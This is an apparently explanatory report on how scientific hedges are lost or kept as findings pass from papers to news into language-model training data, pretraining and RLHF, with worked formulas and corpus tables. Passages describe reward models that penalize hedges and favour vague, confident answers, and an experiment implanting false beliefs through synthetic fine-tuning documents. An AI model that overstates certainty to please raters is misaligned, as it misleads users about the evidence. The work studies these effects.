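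The caveats in Smith and colleagues' sample were surprisingly well placed. Later research contradicted 27 of the 40 findings. About 34% of the articles on those findings had mentioned the need for confirmation, compared with 2% of the articles on findings that held up. Scientists may have sensed which results were shaky and warned reporters about them. But such caveats became rarer, falling from 35% of articles before 2000 to 16% afterwards.

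Hedge words are not consistently lost in this way. Journalists delete "may" from some findings and add it to others, and the average change from the abstract is close to zero. Compared with the discussion section, news probably does lose some hedges, but so does the abstract.

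## How much second-hand science is in training data

Outsiders can compare the amounts of science journalism and science in a corpus (a collection of training text) only if its developers publish what is in it. In Dolma 3 Mix, the corpus used to pretrain the openly documented model Olmo 3, academic documents seem to outweigh science news by a wide margin, even though news stories are plentiful and often free while many papers are behind paywalls. For findings that made headlines, however, retellings probably still outnumber the original papers, and journalists may have broadened the scope of those findings or turned a correlation into a cause.

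### Three ways to count

In a hypothetical set of ten papers, each is 8,000 words long and states its main finding five times, once in each section from the abstract to the conclusions. Twenty journalists cover one of the papers in stories of 600 words each, and no journalist covers the other nine. Each story states the paper's main finding three times, in the headline, in the opening and once further down.

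| Way of counting | The covered paper | Its twenty news stories | All ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token (shown here in words) | 8,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| By document | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| By statement of a finding | 5 | 60 | 50 |

The news stories about the covered paper account for more tokens, documents and statements than the paper itself. With only thirteen stories, the paper would account for slightly more tokens (8,000 words to 7,800), but still fewer documents and statements. All ten papers together account for far more tokens than the stories, but fewer documents and statements.

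The token count is the best guide to how much of each register a model sees, because models are pretrained on text one token at a time. The number of times a particular finding is stated probably matters more for what a model learns about it, since most of a paper is about methods and earlier research. The document count is less informative, but developers often report it.

In real corpora, shares measured in documents can differ widely from shares measured in tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text with 2.5 million abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, but only about 304,000 full arXiv papers. Many authors don't license the full text for reuse. The corpus has eight times as many abstracts as full papers, but the full papers contain eight times as many tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus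 from German academic websites, ten sites supply 36% of the tokens from web pages but only 5% of the pages.

### Research papers in open corpora

These are the shares of tokens in three documented training mixtures, newest first:

| Mixture | Total tokens | Academic documents | General web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix, used for Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Common Pile, as mixed for training | 1.0 trillion | 34.4% | 8.7% |
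| OLMo 2 Mix | 3.9 trillion | 2.0% | 95% |

In Dolma 3 Mix, nearly all the academic text comes from 84 million PDFs, and arXiv papers supply the rest. The PDFs make up 13.6% of the mixture's tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted the mixture with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and found 12.6%, so the choice of tokenizer makes little difference.

Not every academic PDF is a research paper, though. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers started their crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) mainly on academic sites and paper repositories, but it collected such varied documents that they needed rules to remove private ones, such as bank statements. Theses, reports and lecture notes may well remain, so research papers make up somewhat less than 14% of the mixture.

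The older OLMo 2 Mix contained much less academic text, and much of that was probably abstracts. Its main collection of papers averages about 1,500 tokens per document, according to figures in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), while the PDFs in Dolma 3 Mix average about 9,600. An abstract omits most of a paper's methods and caveats, and often sounds more certain than the discussion section.

The Common Pile mixture has the highest share of academic text, though not the largest amount, because it includes only openly licensed or public-domain material. Many scientists publish under open licences, but few newspapers do. News sites supply 0.04% of the mixture's tokens and papers supply hundreds of times as many, although the mixture's web pages may include some more journalism.

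Earlier corpora are not conclusive evidence of what today's models are trained on. C4, released in 2019, consisted of filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pile, from 2020, combined 22 sources.

The leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the composition of their training data. Even developers who release a model's weights rarely publish it, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes the field as becoming less transparent. The laboratories' training data may contain more or less second-hand science than the open datasets.

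### News, blogs and quality filters

The label "web pages" covers sources as different as newspapers and online shops. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text by topic and, separately, by format. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained smaller models to predict its labels.

They also measured how two widely used quality filters change the mix. Developers use such filters to choose the pages most likely to improve a model's test scores. To build the first, FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier on the scores (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced a 15-trillion-token corpus to 1.3 trillion tokens. The second, DCLM, favours pages that resemble chatbot answers and posts from a Reddit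 forum where people explain things in simple terms.

| Share of web tokens | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Organizations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Essays, long reads and similar non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
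| *Topic: science and technology* | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| *Topic: health* | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Before filtering, news articles have more than three times as many tokens as academic writing. After either filter, academic writing has more. Press releases have no category of their own, so their share is unknown, but it can't be more than 3.4%, which is the share for all news from organizations.

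Wettig and colleagues don't give a figure for science news, but they found that topic and format are nearly independent. If news is about science or health as often as other pages are, such news makes up about 1% of the unfiltered text (9.0% × 10.6%). The same calculation gives 2% after the FineWeb-Edu filter, because the filter raises the share of scientific topics by a larger factor than it lowers the share of news. A filter that reduces the overall share of news may therefore increase the share of science news. This is an inference, because filtering could also change how often particular topics and formats occur together.

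Filters respond to style as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing 100,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49. The effect was larger for two similar filters. Filters that favour encyclopedic prose might also favour flat statements over hedged ones, but these scores don't show that.

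Newer filters may remove more news. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) labelled web pages by how long their information stays useful. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text, while reference and educational pages made up 84.3% of the text that stays useful longest. Training small models only on the lasting text improved their results in mathematics and coding, which gives developers a reason to drop news. Science stories might pass such a filter more often than election coverage, because an explanation of how vaccines work stays useful for years.

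### A rough estimate for Dolma 3 Mix

Olmo 3 sorts its web pages by topic but not by format, so its tables don't show the share of science news. The table below gives a rough estimate by applying Wettig and colleagues' percentages to the 4.5 trillion web tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, assuming that topic and format are independent. It counts only pages about science, technology or health.

| If the web pages resemble | News and organizations' announcements | The same, plus blogs and essays |
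|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 60 billion tokens | 200 billion |
| Text chosen by FineWeb-Edu | 125 billion | 530 billion |
| Text chosen by DCLM | 30 billion | 300 billion |

The mixture's academic PDFs and arXiv papers contain about 860 billion tokens, more than any figure in the table. The many health blogs and technology stories that don't report research probably inflate the estimates for second-hand science, but Olmo 3's developers greatly increased the weight of scientific topics, which could make the estimates too low. Some of the PDFs aren't papers, so the margin over the 530 billion figure is also smaller than it looks. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that papers outweigh science news in this corpus, but less safe to say they outweigh all popular writing about science.

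The comparison changes if we count documents. If the stories and announcements average 600 words, the middle column corresponds to between about 50 million and 190 million of them, compared with 84 million academic PDFs. News items alone could therefore be fewer or more numerous than the PDFs, but adding blogs and essays would probably put second-hand documents ahead.

### Paywalls, licences and blocked crawlers

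The Olmo 3 crawler did not bypass paywalls, so the papers it collected are all free to read somewhere. For a paper with no free copy, a model's training data may include only the abstract and news coverage. A laboratory could buy access to full papers from a journal publisher, and estimates based on open corpora would then understate how many its training data contains.

News is becoming harder to collect too. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler. This included 55.4% of the outlets that a media-rating site judged highly factual, but only 3.7% of those it rated low. Blocking may therefore reduce the amount of news in training data while increasing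 the share that comes from unreliable outlets. The ratings don't show whether those outlets also exaggerate science more.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that some news outlets, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others. They attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Two laboratories could therefore have quite different amounts of good journalism in their data.

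Blocking is also imperfect. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, although research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the main AI crawlers obeyed it. Some site owners also block the wrong crawler name. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that 4.5% of websites blocked names that Anthropic did not recognize as its own crawlers, but did not block the one it documented.

A site that blocks crawlers today may still have years of older pages in Common Crawl. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, no longer let Common Crawl fetch those pages. Blocking will therefore affect coverage of new findings first.

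### Copies and repeated passes

Many websites reprint the same press release or news agency story about a finding, but developers remove most of these copies through deduplication. The Olmo 3 team first deleted exact copies, which removed 67% of the web pages that had passed earlier filters. It then deleted near-copies, such as a document that appears on several sites with different headers, which removed 23% of the remaining pages.

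After these steps, a press release that fifty sites had reprinted word for word would appear about once. But if twenty journalists had each rewritten it, all twenty stories would probably remain. Deduplication therefore reduces repetition of a finding by less than the number of deleted pages suggests. Some corpora are also deduplicated less thoroughly. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers looked for near-copies only within each snapshot of Common Crawl, so a story that stayed online could enter the corpus several times.

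Developers then put some repetition back by training more than once on the text they value most. The Common Pile mixture includes six passes over its largest collection of papers. It also includes six passes over news, but there is so little news that this hardly matters. Olmo 3's developers repeated their arXiv papers about 2.4 times on average and allowed up to seven passes over the highest-rated web pages.

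Repetition can change which source contributes more text. If a model is trained six times on the covered paper from the earlier example and once on each news story, the paper contributes more tokens, with 48,000 words to the stories' 12,000, but the stories still contribute more statements, 60 to 30.

### Rewritten web pages

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Varshney and colleagues report that the creators of the Nemotron-CC corpus did this to get more use out of pages with low quality scores. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, avoided text written by language models because its copyright status is uncertain.

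If the original page is a news story about a study, the rewritten version is a third-hand account. Because its wording is new, it may survive deduplication, which would make the finding appear more often in the corpus. The rewriting model could also drop or add a hedge. Varshney and colleagues don't report how much text the Nemotron-CC team rewrote or how much of it concerned science, so we can only guess the size of this effect.

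### Why the imbalance falls on famous findings

Most papers get no news coverage. Even papers that a press office promotes often get none. In the Cardiff group's sample, only about half of the university press releases about correlational studies led to a news story. For an ordinary paper on soil bacteria or bridge joints, a model's training data may contain the paper, its abstract and little else.

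A widely reported study of coffee and heart disease could easily have hundreds of news stories and blog posts in the training data for every copy of the paper. This can't be seen from corpus-wide shares, because papers could make up 90% of all the science a model is trained on while retellings make up nearly all of the material about coffee. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about coffee than about bridge joints, so they would encounter the imbalance more often than the overall figures suggest.

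Scientific papers also contain second-hand accounts of famous findings. A paper that cites the coffee study may summarize it in one sentence of its introduction, without the original caveats. A breakdown of training data by source would still count that sentence as academic text.

The published breakdowns count tokens and documents, not statements of findings, so the claim about famous findings is still an inference. Because Dolma 3 Mix is public, researchers could test the claim by choosing a few hundred findings, some famous and some obscure, and searching the corpus for every sentence that states one of them. Recording which sentences keep the original hedge would show how often a model trained on the corpus had seen each finding with and without the hedge.

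## What pretraining does with hedged and unhedged versions

In pretraining, a model learns to predict its training text, including how often that text hedges, so it can match the text perfectly and still be overconfident about the world. This follows from the mathematics of training. Researchers have tested parts of the process, such as whether models learn what "possibly" means and whether they ignore text labelled as false. But apparently nobody has trained models on hedged and unhedged versions of the same findings and compared the results.

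### Why a model matches its text

Suppose that a share *u* of the passages beginning "Evening walking" continue with "improves sleep", and the rest with "may improve sleep". The model gives the unhedged version a probability of *q* and the hedged version 1 − *q*. The training penalty for each passage, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the version that actually appeared. Over many passages it averages

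$$L(q) = -u\ln q - (1-u)\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{u}{q} + \frac{1-u}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = u$$

If 70% of the passages are unhedged, the average loss is 0.611 when the model gives the unhedged version a probability of 0.7. The loss rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.765 at 0.9. Training therefore penalizes a model for hedging either more or less often than the text does.

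*Scientific Uncertainty in the Press* examined newspaper articles about early biomedical findings. A model that matched those articles exactly would leave out the need for confirmation about four times in five, even though most of the findings didn't hold up.

Training text comes from many types of source, which hedge at different rates. The overall chance of an unhedged statement is the average of these rates, weighted by how likely each source is:

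$$P(\text{unhedged}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} P(s\mid\text{prompt})\,u_s$$

Here *s* is a type of source, such as papers or news, and *u<sub>s</sub>* is the share of its statements that are unhedged. *P*(*s* | prompt) is the probability that a text beginning like the prompt comes from that source. The model doesn't need an explicit list of sources, because any model that matches the statistics of its training text will behave as if it had computed this sum. Real models only approximate those statistics, and probably do worst on findings that rarely appear in their training data.

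### A worked example

The Cardiff group's study of press releases provides rough numbers for the formula. Sumner and colleagues found that 33% of releases about correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper, as did 39% of news stories. Papers are the baseline, so their rate is 0% by definition. The 95 releases that got coverage led to 261 stories, an average of about 2.75 each.

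Imagine a corpus with one paper, one release and 2.75 stories about each finding, and a prompt that gives no hint of the source. Each document then counts equally, and the chance of the stronger claim is

$$\frac{1\times 0 + 1\times 0.33 + 2.75\times 0.39}{4.75} \approx 0.30$$

With twenty stories per finding, the result rises to about 37%. More coverage would bring the model's rate of overstatement closer to the 39% found in the news, but never above it, because an average can't exceed the highest rate that goes into it.

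The result also depends on how much each document counts:

| Weighting | 2.75 stories | 20 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Every document counts once | 30% | 37% |
| The paper states its finding five times, and the release and each story three times | 26% | 36% |
| Developers train on the paper six times and on everything else once | 14% | 30% |

Repeating papers in training halves the rate for a finding with little coverage, but makes much less difference to a famous one.

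These averages combine findings with very different rates of overstatement. News stories overstated the causal claim 81% of the time when the release did and 18% when it didn't. For a finding with 2.75 stories, the chance of the stronger claim is therefore about 68% if the release overstated it and 10% if the release was accurate. The 39% limit applies to the average over all findings, so a model could far exceed it on a particular finding.

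The way a model chooses its words can widen the split. A model that picks each wording in proportion to its probability would overstate the first finding 68% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely wording would overstate the first finding every time and would never overstate the other.

In the example, "stronger than the paper" is used to mean "hedge dropped", which is only roughly right. A release that changes "associated with" to "might increase" counts as stronger even though it adds a hedge. A news story that repeats a paper's own unhedged causal claim doesn't count as stronger.

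The 33% also covers press releases that got no news coverage. Among releases that got coverage, the figure was 36%, which barely changes the result. More seriously, the example leaves out blogs, social media, textbooks and later papers, for which there are no comparable rates.

### How the prompt selects a register

Most prompts give some hint of the source. Suppose a passage begins like a journal article, with a 90% chance of coming from a paper, 2% from a press release and 8% from the news. By the formula, the chance of the stronger causal claim is about 4%. If the passage begins like a headline, the source probabilities might be 2%, 8% and 90%, which raises the chance of the stronger claim to about 38%. The same model could therefore hedge in journal style and assert in news style, and match its training text in both.

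The share of news in the whole corpus therefore matters less than the kind of text a prompt resembles. Someone who asks a chatbot "Does wine cause cancer?" writes more like a visitor to a forum or health website than like a scientist, so a base model would probably continue in the style of those sites even if its corpus contained far more papers.

A few words identifying a source can change what a model writes. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website address at the top for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. They could then steer the model by putting an address in the prompt. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.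 Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. It also reduced toxicity in a model pretrained without addresses, but by less.

None of these tests measured hedging. A medical journal's web address would probably elicit more hedges than a tabloid's, and this would be easy to check on the models that Gao and colleagues have released.

Labels can help even if they mean nothing in themselves. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with codes and concluded that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. They also found that topic labels worked, but *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that addresses sped up pretraining while labels for quality, topic or format did not. A format label comes closest to telling a model that a document is a press release. Even if it doesn't speed up pretraining, such a label could still affect how the model hedges by helping it keep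 registers apart.

Labelling can also backfire. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the labelled models did better on the tasks than the unlabelled ones. In terms of the formula, labels can make a model's estimate of the source less accurate when the prompt is short. This could be a problem for chatbots, since many questions are only a sentence long.

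### What models learn about hedging words

A model could use hedges at the right rate without connecting them to doubt. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested this connection by adding 50 phrases to trivia questions. For example, the prompt might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's", and the model had to supply the answer.

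GPT-3 was right 40% of the time after phrases that strengthened the claim (boosters) and 47% after phrases that weakened it (hedges). Verbs that take a fact for granted, as in "We realize it's", accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which on one set of questions was right 79% of the time after boosters and 82% after hedges. These models are several generations old, so current ones may respond differently.

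To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues looked at posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, in the Pile. They counted how often each kind of phrase appeared per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who answered often used "I think" out of politeness. A model trained on such posts might learn that "I'm sure" tends to come from someone who doesn't know the answer. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

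This explanation is plausible but untested. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on different text to see whether the effect went away, and OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 on the Pile. GPT-3 also seems to have learned some of what the phrases mean. After a weakening phrase, it spread its probability more evenly over the alternative answers, as a doubtful speaker might.

If models do learn who uses a phrase, they might treat "may" in science writing partly as a sign of expertise instead of doubt, because tentative wording is common in experts' papers and flat statements are common in headlines.

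*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each fact, such as the country where someone died, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to sentences with different possible answers. They then added "possibly" or "certainly" to the sentences. Adding "possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently, while phrases such as "I'm 0% confident" had smaller and more variable effects. Kissling and colleagues suggest that models have seen such phrases too rarely to interpret them reliably.

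"Possibly" may have improved calibration because the models treated it as a sign of doubt, or because most of them were overconfident to begin with and anything that evened out their probabilities would have helped. "Certainly" also made two models less overconfident, which is the opposite of what the word should do. Both had been through post-training, so pretraining may not be the cause.

### A corpus with its own symbols for doubt

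Pretraining can teach a model to signal doubt if the corpus does so consistently. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of it is questions, answers and reasoning notes, in which special symbols mark claims as certain or uncertain. In about a fifth of the main question-and-answer examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The developers included these because a model would learn always to answer if every question in the corpus got a confident answer.

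They trained four models on SYNTH, with no separate post-training, and asked each what it knew about 500 subjects from the corpus. They then counted the claims in each response that the Wikipedia article supported. The table compares responses by which kind of symbol was more common in the model's notes.

| Parameters | Claims supported when "certain" symbols dominated | When "uncertain" symbols dominated |
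|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| About 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion in use at a time) | 50% | 41% |

The symbols predicted whether a claim was right in every model except the smallest. That model had still apparently learned to write less when uncertain, since it made slightly fewer claims per subject when its notes were full of symbols for uncertainty (10.6 compared with 11.7).

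This is good evidence that a model can learn a useful signal of doubt just by predicting text. The signal is modest, though, since even the largest model's "certain" responses contained as many unsupported claims as supported ones. The symbols are also easier to learn than English hedges, because each has a fixed meaning and nobody uses them to be polite. The developers didn't test a corpus with only the symbols removed. Removing the notes altogether lowered the 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%, but the notes contain much besides symbols.

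The largest model also declined to answer 67% of the time when asked about subjects missing from SYNTH, compared with 7% for a web-trained model of similar size. Part of this gap is probably because the web-trained model had been trained on text about many of those subjects. When the web-trained model did answer, 81% of its checkable claims were right.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of language models' answers, ordinary English hedges were a weak guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The study can't show whether pretraining or later training caused this pattern.

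### Training on documents that carry a disclaimer

A caveat is separate from the claim it qualifies, so a model might learn the claim without the caveat. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. For each false claim, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents that treated it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a made-up detail about a golfer's career, and others were absurd, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. After the training, they questioned the model to see whether it treated the claim as true.

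In one version, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer warning also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could easily identify the documents as false when asked to judge them, but it didn't seem to use that ability while learning from them.

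Most published findings are at least plausible. If a blunt warning at the top of a document doesn't stop a model from learning a plausible claim, a remark about confounding near the end of a paper may not either.

The result also shows where the mixture formula can fail. A model that perfectly matched these documents would learn to repeat the false claim after a warning, but nothing in them would lead it to repeat the claim elsewhere. Llama repeated the claim even without the warning. The new training data may have contained nothing else on the subject, and so no example of what to write without a warning. Pretraining data usually describes a finding in several ways, which might help a model distinguish them.

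Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false belief in one case, when they trained the model on chats in which an instruction told it to pretend the claim was true. Without the instruction, the model did not treat the claim as true. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

Fine-tuning on invented claims is an imperfect guide to pretraining. The 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens on a single claim, and the model was trained on them in a short burst after pretraining. In pretraining itself, mentions of a finding are scattered among trillions of other tokens. One side effect of the concentration was that the model brought up the claim when answering barely related questions. The documents also all agreed, whereas real coverage of a finding mixes cautious and confident accounts.

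The disclaimers also differ from hedges because they called the claim false, not uncertain, and the text below them still stated it flatly. A hedge is part of the sentence, so the model has to predict the hedge as well as the claim. The model may therefore retain a hedge better than a disclaimer, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test that.

Their scoring is a bigger problem for studying hedging. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If the warnings had made Llama more tentative about the plausible claims, many of those answers could have gone uncounted.

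### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

If models learned more from papers than from tabloids, a simple count of documents would exaggerate the influence of the news. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a small effect of this kind. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

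1. The model read statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
2. The model read new statements with both strings, but no questions or answers about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model had used the statements with the reliable string more. The strings were random, so the model could only have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger when the strings were a more dependable guide.

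When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on statements with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit their other results, and they couldn't explain it. The experiment resembles journalism only loosely, because the unreliable statements were always wrong, while a news story usually gets the basic finding right and overstates how certain it is.

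*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that mixing junk into artificial training data reduced the number of useful facts a model could store. Adding a special token to the useful text, much like putting Wikipedia's name at the top of its articles, made up for part of the loss. This suggests that a model can learn which sources contain facts worth storing. But a press release is much harder to tell from the paper it describes than random junk is from useful text.

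Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such a preference in documents that looked more natural. The model believed the false claims just as much when they replaced the invented experts and institutions with respected real ones or removed them. Putting technical language into lay terms weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the simpler language may not have been the reason.

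It mattered more whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. News stories tend to state their main claim directly and at the top, so they might teach it effectively even if a model has learned that news is less reliable than papers.

Models do respond to sources that appear in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts and found that they preferred the version from the source with the higher presumed credibility. The paper also introduced a fine-tuning method to stop repetition from affecting the choice. The method could matter when a chatbot searches the web and finds one paper and twenty news stories.

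However, a preference in the prompt may not carry over to training. The model trained on documents with disclaimers could recognize those documents as false but still absorbed their plausible claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that treats misjudging a source's reliability and failing to act on a correct judgement as separate errors.

Even a model that learned mainly from reliable sources could pick up overstated findings. A newspaper that reports accurately on elections and court cases can still present correlations as causes.

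### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train one model on hedged findings and another on the same findings without the hedges. None of these studies did this. Zhou and colleagues and Kissling and colleagues changed the prompts, Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers, and SYNTH's developers never trained a model with only the symbols removed.

Researchers could invent a few hundred findings, so that no model would already know them, and have a language model write papers, press releases and news stories about each. They would produce a hedged corpus and an unhedged one, differing only in hedges such as "may" and "suggests". A third corpus would have hedges in the papers but not in the news stories, as often happens in reality. The researchers would mix each corpus into the same ordinary text and pretrain a separate model from scratch on each mixture. Generating the documents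 would be fairly cheap, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for the 40,000 documents they used for each claim.

Wording would be the first thing to measure. If the mixture formula is right, the model trained on the third corpus should hedge when a prompt looks like a paper and state claims without hedges when it looks like a headline. Adding more news stories to the corpus should make the model's answers to neutral questions firmer, but no firmer than the news stories themselves.

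The researchers would also need to measure each model's confidence in the findings. They could ask it to use a finding without stating it, for example by estimating how much longer a group of people would sleep if they took up evening walks. If the models differed only in wording, the one trained on the unhedged corpus would have learned only a more confident style. If that model also relied more heavily on the findings, the missing hedges would have changed what it treats as true. Giving all the models the same post-training would then show whether either difference survives in a finished assistant.

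## How post-training removes or restores hedges

If the raters who judge a model's answers in post-training dislike hedges, the assistant may sound surer than the science justifies, even if its pretraining data was well hedged. Researchers have found that several reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters, penalize hedges. There is less evidence that this bias carries over to the finished assistant, and some post-trained models hedge too much.

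### How a slight preference grows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) passes raters' preferences to the assistant in three steps:

1. Raters read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would pick one over the other.
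3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters choose "Evening walks lengthen sleep" over "Evening walks may lengthen sleep" 55 times in 100. In the usual kind of reward model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the flat answer scores ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20 higher. Developers normally also penalize the assistant for straying too far from the model it started as. In theory, training then settles at

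$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{h}{1-h}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Here *h* is the share of answers with a hedge before reinforcement learning, *h′* is the share afterwards, Δ is the score gap, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a 55–45 preference for unhedged answers, a model that hedged 30% of the time before training hedges about 5% of the time afterwards if β is 0.1, and 26% of the time if β is 1. The same preference can therefore remove most of the hedges or hardly any, depending on β, which developers choose for other reasons.

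Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows that the two explanations are compatible. The value of *h* depends on the mixture of sources in pretraining, and post-training then multiplies the odds.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public collections of paired answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, plain text beat both hedged and boosted text by about 9%, and boosted text beat hedged text by 8%.

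Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. The figures also suggest that raters like plain statements, a preference that would remove hedges just as well. Readers take plain statements as confident. In one of the team's experiments, 25 people deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answers about obscure capital cities relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones.

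These comparisons can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. The answers in each pair differ in many ways, and hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. One of the four collections is also labelled synthetic, so people may not have made its choices.

Reward models allow a cleaner test because researchers can change only the hedge. Zhou and colleagues used a reward model trained on these collections to score different ways of opening an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores work as in the example above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that raters choose the plain version. The raters' actual choices never favored one side that strongly. But the test phrases were far shorter than most answers that raters compare, so the scores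 may exaggerate the bias.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and checked how often the hedged answers still scored higher than a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Drop after a correction |
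|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the one Zhou and colleagues tested) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Even without a hedge, the oldest model chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems only about half the time. Its accuracy had little room to fall, so its small penalty isn't a sign of better judgement.

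Adding "I'm not entirely sure" makes a correct answer less useful, so some penalty for hedging is reasonable. But the same phrase makes a wrong answer less harmful, and on MMLU exam questions the three Skywork models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2% to 6% of the time.

To correct the reward model, Fein and colleagues compared its internal activity on hedged and plain answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction before scoring. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether such an assistant would hedge better.

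*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) took that step for confidence given as a score. The reward models it tested favoured high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Two modified forms of reinforcement learning reduced the assistants' calibration error while keeping their performance comparable to standard training.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models prefer vague answers, which make broad claims with few specifics, more than people do. An assistant trained on reward models' scores might drop both "may" and the details that limit a claim's scope.

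### Which training step changes the wording

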